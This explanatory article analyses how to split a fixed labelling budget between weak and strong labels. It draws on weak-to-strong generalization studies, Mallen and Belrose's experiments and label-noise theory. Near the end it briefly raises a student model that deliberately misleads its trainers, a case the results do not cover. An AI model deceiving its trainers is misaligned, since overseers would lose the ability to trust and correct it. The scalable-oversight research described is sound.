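# How to split a fixed labelling budget between cheap weak labels and expensive strong labels

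## What is the choice between weak and strong labels?

A label is the answer that a person or a program attaches to an example so that a machine learning model can learn from it. The example might be a photograph labelled "cat", or two hundred lines of code labelled "contains a security flaw". Someone with a fixed labelling budget can spend it on many cheap, weak labels that are often wrong, on a few expensive, strong labels that are mostly right, or on some of each.

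Developers of a large language model choose between weak and strong labels late in training. They first pretrain the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining needs no hand-made labels, and it gives the model a good deal of information about programming, law and medicine, though some of it is hard to extract. The developers then use labelled examples for supervised fine-tuning, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the output matches the labels more closely. By this stage the model may already contain more information about the task than the labeller has.

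*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) describes a case in which an AI system writes complex software and its owner wants to know whether the code has security holes. A second model, the student, could check it if trained on labelled code. A strong label would come from a security engineer who reads the code, traces where untrusted input goes and tries to build a working attack. A weak label might come from a small model's guess, a rule that flags functions known to be dangerous, or a contractor with two minutes per file. The source of the weak labels is called the weak supervisor.

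Weak supervisors can make random or systematic errors. A tired contractor sometimes hits the wrong key, but these random errors mostly cancel out when there are enough labels. A rule that checks one file at a time misses every flaw that depends on two files, and collecting more labels from the same rule doesn't correct this systematic error.

### The budget constraint

A buyer with a labelling budget B can afford any combination that satisfies

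B = c_w·n_w + c_s·n_s

where c_w and c_s are the prices of one weak and one strong label, and n_w and n_s are the numbers bought. The cost ratio is k = c_s / c_w, the number of weak labels that the buyer gives up for each strong one. If a weak label costs 10 cents and a strong label $1, the ratio is 10, and $1,000 buys 10,000 weak labels, or 1,000 strong ones, or 5,000 weak and 500 strong.

Weak labels make up a larger share of the labels than of the spending, because each one costs less. If a strong label costs 10 times as much as a weak one and 90 out of 100 labels are weak, the weak labels cost 90 units and the strong ones cost 100. The weak share of spending is then 90/190, or about 47%. If a fraction f of the labels is weak and the cost ratio is k, the weak share of spending is f / (f + k(1 − f)). The gap between the two shares grows quickly with k.

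| Cost ratio | Weak share of spending when 90% of labels are weak | Weak share of labels when half the money goes to each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 91% |
| 100 | 8% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.9% |

Mallen and Belrose report their best splits as fractions of the number of labels. Weak labels cost less than strong ones, so their share of the labels is larger than their share of the spending.

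### What labels cost

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) give costs for ordinary annotation in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, a study of how to divide a budget between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They put human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example, based on papers from 2021 and 2024, and synthetic annotation, where a model writes the label, at about $0.001. By these figures, a human label costs 500 to 1,000 times as much as a synthetic one.

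Training compute costs very little compared with human labels. Wang and colleagues measured it at $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example, depending on the model and the training method. It is less negligible compared with synthetic labels. The highest figure, for a model with 8 billion parameters, is nearly a third of the price of a synthetic label, and training a student ten times larger on that label would probably cost more than buying it. The budget equation omits training compute, so it suits expensive labels better than very cheap ones.

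Experts cost far more and are usually hired at an hourly rate. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is near the top of the market. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey by the job board AITraining.jobs, the median advertised rate in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, for roles open to US residents.

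The price of a strong label depends on the hourly rate and how long the judgement takes. If the security engineer earned between $24 and $300 an hour and spent half an hour on each piece of code, a strong label would cost $12 to $150 in wages alone. That would be 24 to 300 times the cost of a 50-cent human label, and 12,000 to 150,000 times the cost of a synthetic label. These ratios are rough, but all of them are well above the ratio of 10 assumed for most of the results in Mallen and Belrose.

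### The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments

Much of the interest in weak labels for strong models comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available, so the team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

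The team fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on these weak labels, including the errors. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and took its accuracy as the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

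Their yardstick, which later work has kept, is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor spots security flaws with 70% accuracy, and the large model reaches 85% with weak labels and 90%, the ceiling, with correct ones. The PGR is (85 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Because PGR is relative, it doesn't show the size of the gain, which matters when deciding how to spend a budget. A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89.5% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.75, although the student has gained only 1.5 points.

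Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied greatly by task. On 22 language classification datasets, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, it was about 10% and almost never passed 20%. The reward modelling result is discouraging because preference judgements are what developers collect from people to steer chatbots.

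For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss to the training objective. This loss rewards the student for keeping its own prediction even when it differs from the weak label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with it.

Buying more weak labels can make the student worse. A student that perfectly fits an unlimited supply of weak labels will reproduce its supervisor, including the mistakes, so its PGR will be zero. In the experiments, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before completing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. However, finding that point requires correct labels, so the team counted it as cheating.

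The team trained the student only on weak labels. They used correct labels to make the supervisor, set the ceiling and score the methods, but didn't count the cost of those labels against a budget. In one side test, they did use both kinds on the same model, fine-tuning it on weak labels and then fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on correct labels. The probe reached 78% accuracy, against 72% for a probe without the weak stage and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The team ran this test to study the model's internals and didn't assign costs to the labels. Mallen and Belrose point out that the 2023 work never tried spending part of the budget on fewer, better labels. When they tried it, they found some budget ranges where using only weak labels was best, others where a mixture was best, and others where using only strong labels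 was best.

### How the results have moved since

Theorists have since tried to explain why a student would outperform its supervisor. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that the student's expected error is at most the supervisor's error, minus a measure of how far the two disagree, plus a remainder. When the remainder is small, the gain comes from disagreement with the supervisor, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

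Scores have risen sharply, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used an open model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding on new datasets.

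Weak labels can bring a student model close to its maximum performance, but it is less clear whether the same approach works in other settings. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to how they read out the large model's own preferences, which gave too faint a signal to correct the weak labels.

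The search that reached a PGR of 0.97 also relied on correct labels throughout. The agents had none to train on, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Somebody with a new task and no correct labels could not repeat the search for $18,000, because getting those labels would be the largest expense.

### Elicitation and teaching

Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to work because, they argued, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and the supervisor only has to draw that out. Training a model to use knowledge it already has is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching, which adds something the model lacked.

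Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the distinction into a quantity. Loss, in their scheme, is the number of bits it takes to encode the correct label given the model's prediction. A student that is guessing on a yes-or-no question pays one bit per label, and a student that is confidently right pays almost nothing. The excess description length is

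EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L)

where ℓ_i is the loss on label i just before the student trains on it, and L is the finished student's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much usable information the student took from the labels. Suppose that a student starts by guessing and ends at 0.2 bits per label. If the loss drops to that level after five labels, the sum is about 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. If it falls steadily over 5,000 labels, the average excess is 0.4 and the sum is about 2,000 bits.

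*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a single example can elicit a large part of what a model can do. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Partial knowledge also helps. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learning the identifier codes of medical terms was fastest to learn the codes it already partly knew.

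*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar result in a setting closer to production. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the released model's alignment scores after training on about 2,400 examples. Published open pipelines use a hundred to a thousand times as many, but the comparison is loose because the 2,400 examples addressed only ten specific failures.

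For a buyer of security labels, the choice therefore depends heavily on what the student learned in pretraining. If the student can already recognise a certain kind of flaw, the labels mainly have to indicate which question to answer, and a set with many mistakes can do that. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* notes that even examples with random labels make a task clearer to a pretrained model. If that kind of flaw first appeared after pretraining ended, the student has to learn to recognise it from the labels, and wrong labels give it wrong information.

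Strong labels can be the better choice for elicitation when a handful of examples is enough. Ten labels at $150 each cost $1,500, and they avoid a weak supervisor's bias. The case for strong labels improves with larger students. Mallen and Belrose found that 256 to 1,024 correct examples drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew about a set of exam questions, while the same numbers did not work reliably on an 8-billion-parameter model.

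The published results may also overstate how well elicitation works. Burns and colleagues warn that their models had probably seen questions similar to the test questions during pretraining, in text written by people who knew the answers. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to elicit. They add that a future model may be very good at predicting what its human supervisors will say, including their errors, which would make it more likely than their student models to imitate its supervisors rather than learn the task.

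The buyer also cannot tell how many labels the task needs by testing the student before training. Donoway and colleagues observe that a student with a latent ability can get the same score at that stage as one without it. The two differ in how fast their loss falls once they train on labels, so the buyer has to pay for some labels before knowing how many are needed.

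## What happened when researchers varied the split?

Mallen and Belrose ran the first direct test of how to divide a labelling budget. They trained a student model on many combinations of weak and strong labels, set a price for each kind, and looked for the combination that gave the most accurate student at each budget. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Shlegeris had asked for research on this trade-off and how it changes as models grow. Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to buy far fewer and much more expensive labels than they do now.

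### How the experiment worked

The two researchers worked at EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models. They turned standard language tests into yes-or-no questions. For example, in HellaSwag, a model reads the start of a scene and judges whether a proposed continuation is correct. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and CosmosQA contains short passages from which the model has to infer the answer. Half of the test questions had the answer "yes", so a model that guessed would score 50%.

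The weak supervisor was usually Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of each task, then used its predictions as weak labels and the datasets' own answers as strong labels. The student was Llama-3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor.

The researchers priced a strong label at $1 and a weak one at $0.50, $0.10 or $0.01, which gives cost ratios of 2, 10 and 100. These dollars are fictitious, since strong labels for the tasks they had in mind cost orders of magnitude more than a real dollar. A budget of $257 means enough money for 257 strong labels, which would be $38,550 if each label were a security engineer's verdict costing $150.

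Their basic method was sequential fine-tuning, which works as follows:

1. The researchers give the student a new output layer, which starts with random values and learns to produce a yes-or-no answer.
2. The student trains on the weak labels. It adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, a technique called LoRA. Every 50 steps or fewer, the researchers check it against weak labels that they held back. After four checks in a row without a real improvement, they stop and return to the best version.
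3. The student continues from that version on a separate set of examples with strong labels, under the same stopping rule. The held-back labels are now strong ones.

If a purchase contains only one kind of label, the student skips the stage that uses the other kind. The score at each check is the AUROC, the probability that the student ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

The held-back labels also come out of the budget, so someone who buys 64 strong labels trains on fewer than 64. This is stricter than the 2023 experiments, where finding the best point to stop training required correct labels from outside the budget. The drawback is that held-back weak labels can't be used to detect when the student starts copying its supervisor's mistakes, because copying them raises its score on those labels.

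### Three ranges of budget

When a strong label cost 10 times as much as a weak one, buying only weak labels worked best on average over five tasks for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best from $256 to $512, and only strong labels worked best from $1,024. Mallen and Belrose call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes. They don't assign budgets between $64 and $256 to a regime, so the first boundary is somewhere in that range.

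The researchers attribute the pattern to diminishing returns. The first weak labels improve the student because most of them are right. After enough weak labels, the student nearly stops improving, and the next dollar is better spent on strong labels. A very small budget runs out before that point. A buyer with a large budget can afford enough strong labels to train the student almost as far as it will go, and so has no use for weak ones.

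Mallen and Belrose's detailed results are averages over the HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the best split they found with sequential fine-tuning. The first figure in brackets is the weak share of labels, rounded as in their paper. The second is the weak share of spending, calculated from that rounded figure and the cost ratio.

| Budget | Weak label at $0.50 | Weak label at $0.10 | Weak label at $0.01 |
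|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | – | – | 60% (100%, 100%) |
| $17 | 50% (0%, 0%) | 60% (100%, 100%) | 70% (100%, 100%) |
| $65 | 56% (90%, 82%) | 70% (100%, 100%) | 74% (100%, 100%) |
| $257 | 63% (90%, 82%) | 77% (90%, 47%) | 77% (90%, 8%) |
| $1,025 | 80% (0%, 0%) | 82% (30%, 4%) | 82% (30%, 0.4%) |
| $4,097 | 87% (0%, 0%) | 87% (0%, 0%) | 87% (0%, 0%) |

Weak labels did very well at small budgets. At 10 cents each, 650 of them cost $65 and were enough for 70% accuracy. Spending $257 on strong labels alone gave at most 63%, because no split of that budget beat 63% when weak labels cost 50 cents, and buying 257 strong labels was one of the options. Weak labels therefore gave at least seven points more accuracy for about a quarter of the money.

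The three regimes are clearest at a cost ratio of 10. At a ratio of 2, no budget in the table favours weak labels alone. With $17, the model scored 50%, no better than guessing, and with $65 and $257, most but not all of the money went on weak labels.

The table also differs slightly from the five-task average. At about $1,024, strong labels alone do best in the five-task average, while the three-task table has 30% weak labels at $1,025. The difference in money is tiny, since a buyer with the full $1,025 to spend would put about $42 into 420 weak labels and $983 into strong ones.

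At $257, by contrast, converting from share of labels to share of spending makes a large difference. The best purchase was 90% weak labels by number at every price, but weak labels took 82% of the spending when they cost 50 cents each, 47% at 10 cents and 8% at one cent. Advice to spend half the budget on weak labels would fit only the 10-cent case.

Even these shares are approximate, because Mallen and Belrose round the weak fraction to one decimal place. A reported 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, so at a cost ratio of 10, weak labels could account for anywhere from 36% to 66% of the spending. The rounding matters more when weak labels are very cheap. At a ratio of 100, a purchase with 99% weak labels is reported as 1.0, although about half the money went to strong labels. The 100% entries in the last column may therefore include some spending on strong labels.

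### A coarse search

Mallen and Belrose conclude that the overall pattern is not very sensitive to the price of weak labels. For sequential fine-tuning and three variants of it, all twelve accuracies at budgets of $257 and above are identical whether a weak label costs 10 cents or 1 cent, as are their error bars and weak fractions. The most likely reason is that Mallen and Belrose trained each combination of labels once per seed and then calculated the cost of the same runs at each price.

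If so, the best run at $257 left about $110 unspent when weak labels cost a cent each. With weak labels at 10 cents, the full budget would buy about 1,200 of them and 135 strong labels. With weak labels at a cent, the same labels cost about $147. Either spending the other $110 would not have improved the results, or the researchers hadn't tried a combination that used it well.

The combinations seem to have been far apart. Accuracy was 60% with a budget of 170 weak labels, still 60% with 500, and 70% with 650. A student that gains nothing from 330 extra labels is unlikely to gain ten points from the next 150, so probably no run between 170 and 500 improved on 60%. The best split for a real buyer could easily lie between two points in the table.

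At the largest budgets, the researchers could not test every split, because some datasets were too small for the splits that bought mostly weak labels. At 10 cents each, $4,097 would buy 40,970 weak labels. The finding that strong labels work best at these budgets is still plausible, given how little weak labels contributed at $1,025.

### How much better was the mixture?

The mixed regime is the new finding, so it matters how much better a mixture did than buying only weak or only strong labels. Mallen and Belrose list only the best purchase for each budget, but no other purchase within that budget can have done better. Their three price tables together therefore put upper limits on how well the alternatives can have done. The next table shows this for a budget of $257 with weak labels at 10 cents each. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs that differ only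 in their random seed.

| Method | Only weak labels | Only strong labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | at most 74% ± 1 | at most 63% ± 4 | 77% ± 2 |
| With a two-example prompt | at most 75% ± 2 | 73% ± 10 | 77% ± 3 |

With plain sequential fine-tuning, the mixture clearly beat strong labels alone. It also beat weak labels alone by at least three points, but the error bars just touch. These bars show the standard deviation across three runs, and the uncertainty in each average is smaller by a factor of about 1.7. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The mixture probably has a real but small advantage over weak labels alone.

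The second row comes from a variant that adds two worked examples to the student's prompt, and here the evidence for a mixture is weaker. The mixture beats weak labels by at least two points and strong labels by four, but the error bars overlap in both cases. Results with about 256 strong labels had a standard deviation of ten points, so those labels worked well in some runs and badly in others. Much of the benefit of weak labels at this budget may come from reliably showing the student what the task is, which the prompt does for less money.

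At $1,025 the advantage nearly disappears. The mixture reached 82% against 80% for strong labels alone, or 84% against 83% with the prompt.

The way of choosing a winner also favours mixtures. Each budget allows one all-weak option, one all-strong option and many mixtures, and the tables show the highest average among them all. That average will be high partly by luck. A fairer test would pick the best mixture from one set of runs and measure it again on new runs.

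Wang and colleagues found similar noise when they divided a budget between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At budgets below 5,000, the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next, so they left those budgets out of their main analysis. When they checked them separately, they found the same general trends, but weaker.

### Other ways to use the same labels

Mallen and Belrose also compared sequential fine-tuning with four alternatives. These are the accuracies with weak labels at 10 cents, each for the best split that the method allowed:

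| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | – | 60 ± 3 | 70 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| With a two-example prompt | – | 63 ± 7 | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 3 | 84 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |
| With uncertainty sampling | – | 60 ± 2 | 70 ± 2 | 79 ± 1 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| With the confidence loss | – | 59 ± 2 | 69 ± 3 | 76 ± 3 | 82 ± 2 | 86 ± 1 |
| Few-shot prompting alone | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 |

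Few-shot prompting involves no training. The researchers put labelled examples into the prompt, in a new random order each time, and have the student label the next one. It is the only method with a reported result at $5 when weak labels cost 10 cents. It stayed at 58% at every budget because a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. The researchers also expect it to do worse on tasks that look less like pretraining text.

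Putting two examples in the prompt and then fine-tuning was the best method at most budgets. It beat plain fine-tuning by five points at $65 and by a point or two at the largest budgets. At $257 there was no gain in this table, though with 50-cent weak labels the average rose from 63% to 73%, with a standard deviation of ten points.

When Mallen and Belrose varied the number and quality of the examples in the prompt, the results hardly changed, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a lot. They therefore put weak labels in the prompt. This finding fits the idea that the prompt mainly makes the task clear to the student, and it means a buyer should use the strong labels for fine-tuning.

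Uncertainty sampling changes which examples get a strong label. After the weak stage, the researchers buy strong labels for the examples where the student's probability is closest to 50%. This gave the best result at $257, 79% against 77% for a random choice, but made no difference at larger budgets. The experts can't start until the weak stage is over, and searching for uncertain examples may also cost something. Uncertainty sampling was the only alternative to random choice that the study tried.

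The confidence loss greatly helped the largest students in the 2023 experiments but did not help here. It matched plain fine-tuning at $1,025 and was a point worse at the other budgets. Llama-3 8B may be too small to benefit, as the smaller students were in 2023. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* tested the same supervisor and student on 21 datasets, using only weak labels. The students consistently outperformed their supervisors, and the confidence loss was the only modified method that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

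With a budget of $1,025, three methods reached 82% accuracy at their best splits, though those splits differed widely. Plain sequential fine-tuning did best when 30% of the labels were weak, which took 4% of the money. With uncertainty sampling or the confidence loss, the best split was 90% weak labels, which took 47% of the money. Because the methods differ, this isn't a clean comparison of splits, but a buyer with that budget could probably move a lot of money between weak and strong labels without losing much accuracy.

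### Better weak labels and larger students

To test better weak labels, Mallen and Belrose replaced the supervisor with Qwen-1.5 4B, which is eight times as large. Weak labels alone became more effective and the mixed regime became less pronounced, as one would expect if strong labels serve to correct errors in the weak ones. The comparison kept the price of a weak label at 10 cents, but a real buyer would normally pay more for better weak labels and would have to weigh that against buying more of the cheaper ones.

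To test the effect of a larger student, the researchers used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on dozens of subjects. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. They were 70.2% accurate and again cost a tenth as much as strong labels. The students were Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size.

Larger students needed fewer labels, as the Llama-3 70B results in the previous section suggested. GPT-4o-mini needed the fewest, reaching 92% with ten strong labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service would accept. Weak labels weren't worth buying for it at any budget the researchers could test.

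Size may not be the reason, because GPT-4o-mini differed from the Llama students in other ways. OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may contain optimisations that outsiders can't see. The researchers also had to use the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", while the Llama students had to learn a new output layer. A student with a random output layer needs some labels just to learn how to answer, and weak labels are enough for that.

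The training schedule also differed, because OpenAI's service did not allow early stopping. The researchers instead gave every student in this test a fixed schedule based on the number of examples. With fewer than 30 examples, for instance, training ran for roughly 100 steps of one example each. Students can get worse when they train on weak labels for too long, so a fixed schedule may make those labels look less useful than they would with a good stopping rule.

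Mallen and Belrose call their results weak evidence that the mixed regime exists for students of every size, but at smaller budgets for larger students. Their caution seems fair, since they had only two students of known size from the same family. If the trend holds, a frontier model of 2026 would need very few strong labels before weak ones stopped being worthwhile, at least on tasks it already knows from pretraining.

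### What the budgets leave out

The weak supervisor was more expensive than the prices suggest. It had trained on 8,000 correct labels for each task, which would cost $8,000 at the study's price for a strong label, almost twice the largest budget in the tables. Someone with those labels could train the student on them directly, and about half as many were enough for 87% accuracy.

Mallen and Belrose used the trained model as a substitute for a cheap human labeller, who would know something about the task without a training set. They could therefore reasonably leave the model's 8,000 training labels out of the budget. A buyer who plans to get weak labels from a small fine-tuned model should count the labels used to train it, unless they already exist for another reason.

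The weak labels may also be better than such a supervisor could produce on new material, because the student's training pool included the 8,000 examples that the supervisor had learned from. Models usually do better on examples they have already seen with the answers. The pool also held up to 50,500 new examples, so the 8,000 made up about 14% of a full pool and a larger share of a smaller one.

A small model's mistakes could also differ from a person's. A hurried contractor makes mistakes by getting tired, following rules of thumb and trusting code that looks tidy. Nobody has shown that Qwen-1.5 0.5B makes similar mistakes on HellaSwag, and its mistakes could be easier or harder for a student model to ignore.

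All the tasks had two possible answers. Mallen and Belrose argue that a yes-or-no judgement covers many practical uses, such as deciding whether a piece of code is safe. They expect extra difficulties when a model has to write a long answer or act over many steps, as in reinforcement learning.

The models in the study were also much less accurate than a security check needs to be. The best accuracy in the three-task tables was 88%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU. The benchmarks aren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%. At that level, the researchers think strong labels might matter more, because they settle borderline cases, or less, because the student has already learned what the task is. The results don't cover a student that deliberately misleads its trainers.

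When Mallen presented the paper online, one reader called it a great first attempt but still did not feel that the question had been answered. The reader asked for tests closer to the real problem, such as predicting which of an AI agent's two attempts at a difficult task is better. The reader also thought human labellers might be needed, in case their weak labels differ from a model's in some important way. To test the effect of model size, the reader wanted a family of models that differ in little else. Llama 3 had only about three such models at the time, so the work might have to be done inside an AI company.

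### Tests since 2024

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication with the same tasks, prices and training method. Some later work focuses on getting more out of weak labels rather than on how many to buy. For example, *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate which weak labels are likely to be correct, and trains on a selection of them.

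The nearest independent test comes from medical imaging. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) varied the numbers of expert and machine labels on three sets of images: lymph-node tissue, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Their main source of weak labels was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical figures and captions. It labelled the images from a written prompt, so it needed no correctly labelled examples for the task.

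Weak labels helped when there were few expert labels and did harm when there were many. On the tissue images, the results for one of the students were as follows, measured by AUROC:

| Expert labels | No weak labels | 1,000 weak labels | 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.857 |
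| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.874 |

On average, weak labels stopped helping at about 100 expert labels for the tissue images, between 20 and 50 for the skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for the chest X-rays. The number also varied widely within a task. On the chest X-rays, weak labels stopped helping at 50 expert labels for the category "no finding" but still helped with pneumonia at 5,000.

This supports the broad pattern in Mallen and Belrose, but the reason for dropping weak labels is different. In their experiment, buying a weak label leaves less money for strong ones. Xu, James and Ryu set no prices and added weak labels to the expert ones, and accuracy still fell, so there can be too many weak labels even when they are free.

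Training on both kinds of label at once, with equal weight, probably made the harm worse, because the 50,000 weak labels outnumbered the 5,000 expert ones. In sequential fine-tuning, the strong labels come last and can correct what the student learned from the weak ones. Weak labels are attractive for large language models when the student is more capable than its supervisor, but these students were small image models with 8 million to 89 million parameters, while their supervisor, BiomedCLIP, had 400 million.

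Xu, James and Ryu derive a rule from their results that requires setting aside 10 to 50 expert labels for checking. The buyer trains a student on the remaining expert labels alone, and adds weak labels only if the student scores below the level that weak labels can reach. The rule was right in 39 of 42 cases, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear.

The language results are roughly consistent with this rule. With plain sequential fine-tuning, weak labels alone took Llama-3 8B to about 74%. Strong labels alone gave at most 63% with 257 labels and gave 80% with 1,025, so they passed the weak-label result somewhere in between. Over the same range, the mixture's clear advantage over strong labels alone almost disappeared.

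*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares four language models trained on 1,497 human labels with the same models trained on labels from a large language model. With equal numbers of labels, the models trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Using all 11,451 machine labels, more than seven times as many, narrowed that lead to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

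The machine labels cost less than 70 cents in total, including a trial of three candidate labellers. The human labels would cost about $750 at 50 cents each, the low end of the price range for human annotation in the previous section. Each human label would then cost more than 8,000 times as much as a machine label, a ratio far outside the range that Mallen and Belrose tested. At that ratio, the buyer can afford practically all the weak labels they want, so the budget decision is mostly how many strong labels to add.

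## How many weak labels is one strong label worth?

The number of weak labels needed to train the student as well as one strong label depends on how often the weak labels are wrong, and even more on whether their errors are random or systematic. The cost ratio doesn't show this number. The number stays roughly fixed if the errors are random, but rises as weak labels accumulate if the errors are systematic. Systematic errors also limit the total value of the weak labels, however many there are.

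### Random errors

Suppose the labels answer a yes-or-no question and each weak label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the example. Labels that are 70% accurate have η = 0.3. Training favours the student whose answers best match the labels, so the value of weak labels depends on how clearly they distinguish a better student from a worse one.

A student that errs on a fraction e of the examples disagrees with the weak label in two cases. Either the label is right and the student is wrong, or the label is wrong and the student is right. Adding the two probabilities gives

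disagreement = (1 − η)·e + η·(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)·e

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey by Diochnos (2026), traces this formula to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the random-noise model in 1988. With 70% accurate labels, a student that errs on 10% of examples disagrees with 34% of the labels, and a student that errs on 20% disagrees with 38%. The better student still scores better, but its lead shrinks from ten percentage points to four, a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong (0.3 here).

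A smaller lead takes more labels to detect, because the chance variation in a measured disagreement rate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the lead is 0.4 times as large, the buyer needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels to detect it as reliably. One weak label therefore carries about (1 − 2η)² of the information in a strong one.

| Accuracy of weak labels | 1 − 2η | Value of one weak label, in strong labels | Weak labels needed to match one strong label | Value of ten weak labels |
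|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The last column shows what the price of one strong label buys in weak labels at a cost ratio of 10. At that ratio, weak labels with 60% accuracy are a worse buy than strong labels, those with 70% accuracy are somewhat better, and those with 90% accuracy are more than six times better.

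In general, weak labels with random errors are the better buy if k(1 − 2η)² is greater than 1, where k is the cost of a strong label divided by the cost of a weak one and η is the weak labels' error rate. Weak labels need to be 85% accurate at a cost ratio of 2, 66% at 10 and 55% at 100. The low estimate for a security engineer's verdict is 12,000 times the cost of a synthetic label, and at that ratio 50.5% accuracy would be enough.

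Angluin and Laird's theorem gives a sufficient number of labels. If a learner chooses among |H| candidate rules, one of which is perfect, then the best match to the labels will have an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of labels reaches

m = 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²·(1 − 2η)²)

The proof follows the same reasoning as above. A rule with an error rate of ε or more disagrees with the labels at least ε(1 − 2η) more often than the perfect rule does. If the learner measures every rule's disagreement rate to within half of that gap, it won't choose any such rule. With a million candidate rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 3,500 labels if they are nearly all correct, 22,000 at 70% accuracy and 88,000 at 60%. The ratios between these figures are useful, but the figures themselves are unsuitable for planning a fine-tuning run, because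 a pretrained model doesn't start from a list of equally plausible rules.

A better learning algorithm can't remove the factor of (1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that for the hardest problems the number of labels must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², even for a learner that can train on quantum data. If one of the candidates is perfect, a strong label can be worth up to twice as much as in the table, because a single correct label rules out any candidate that gets it wrong.

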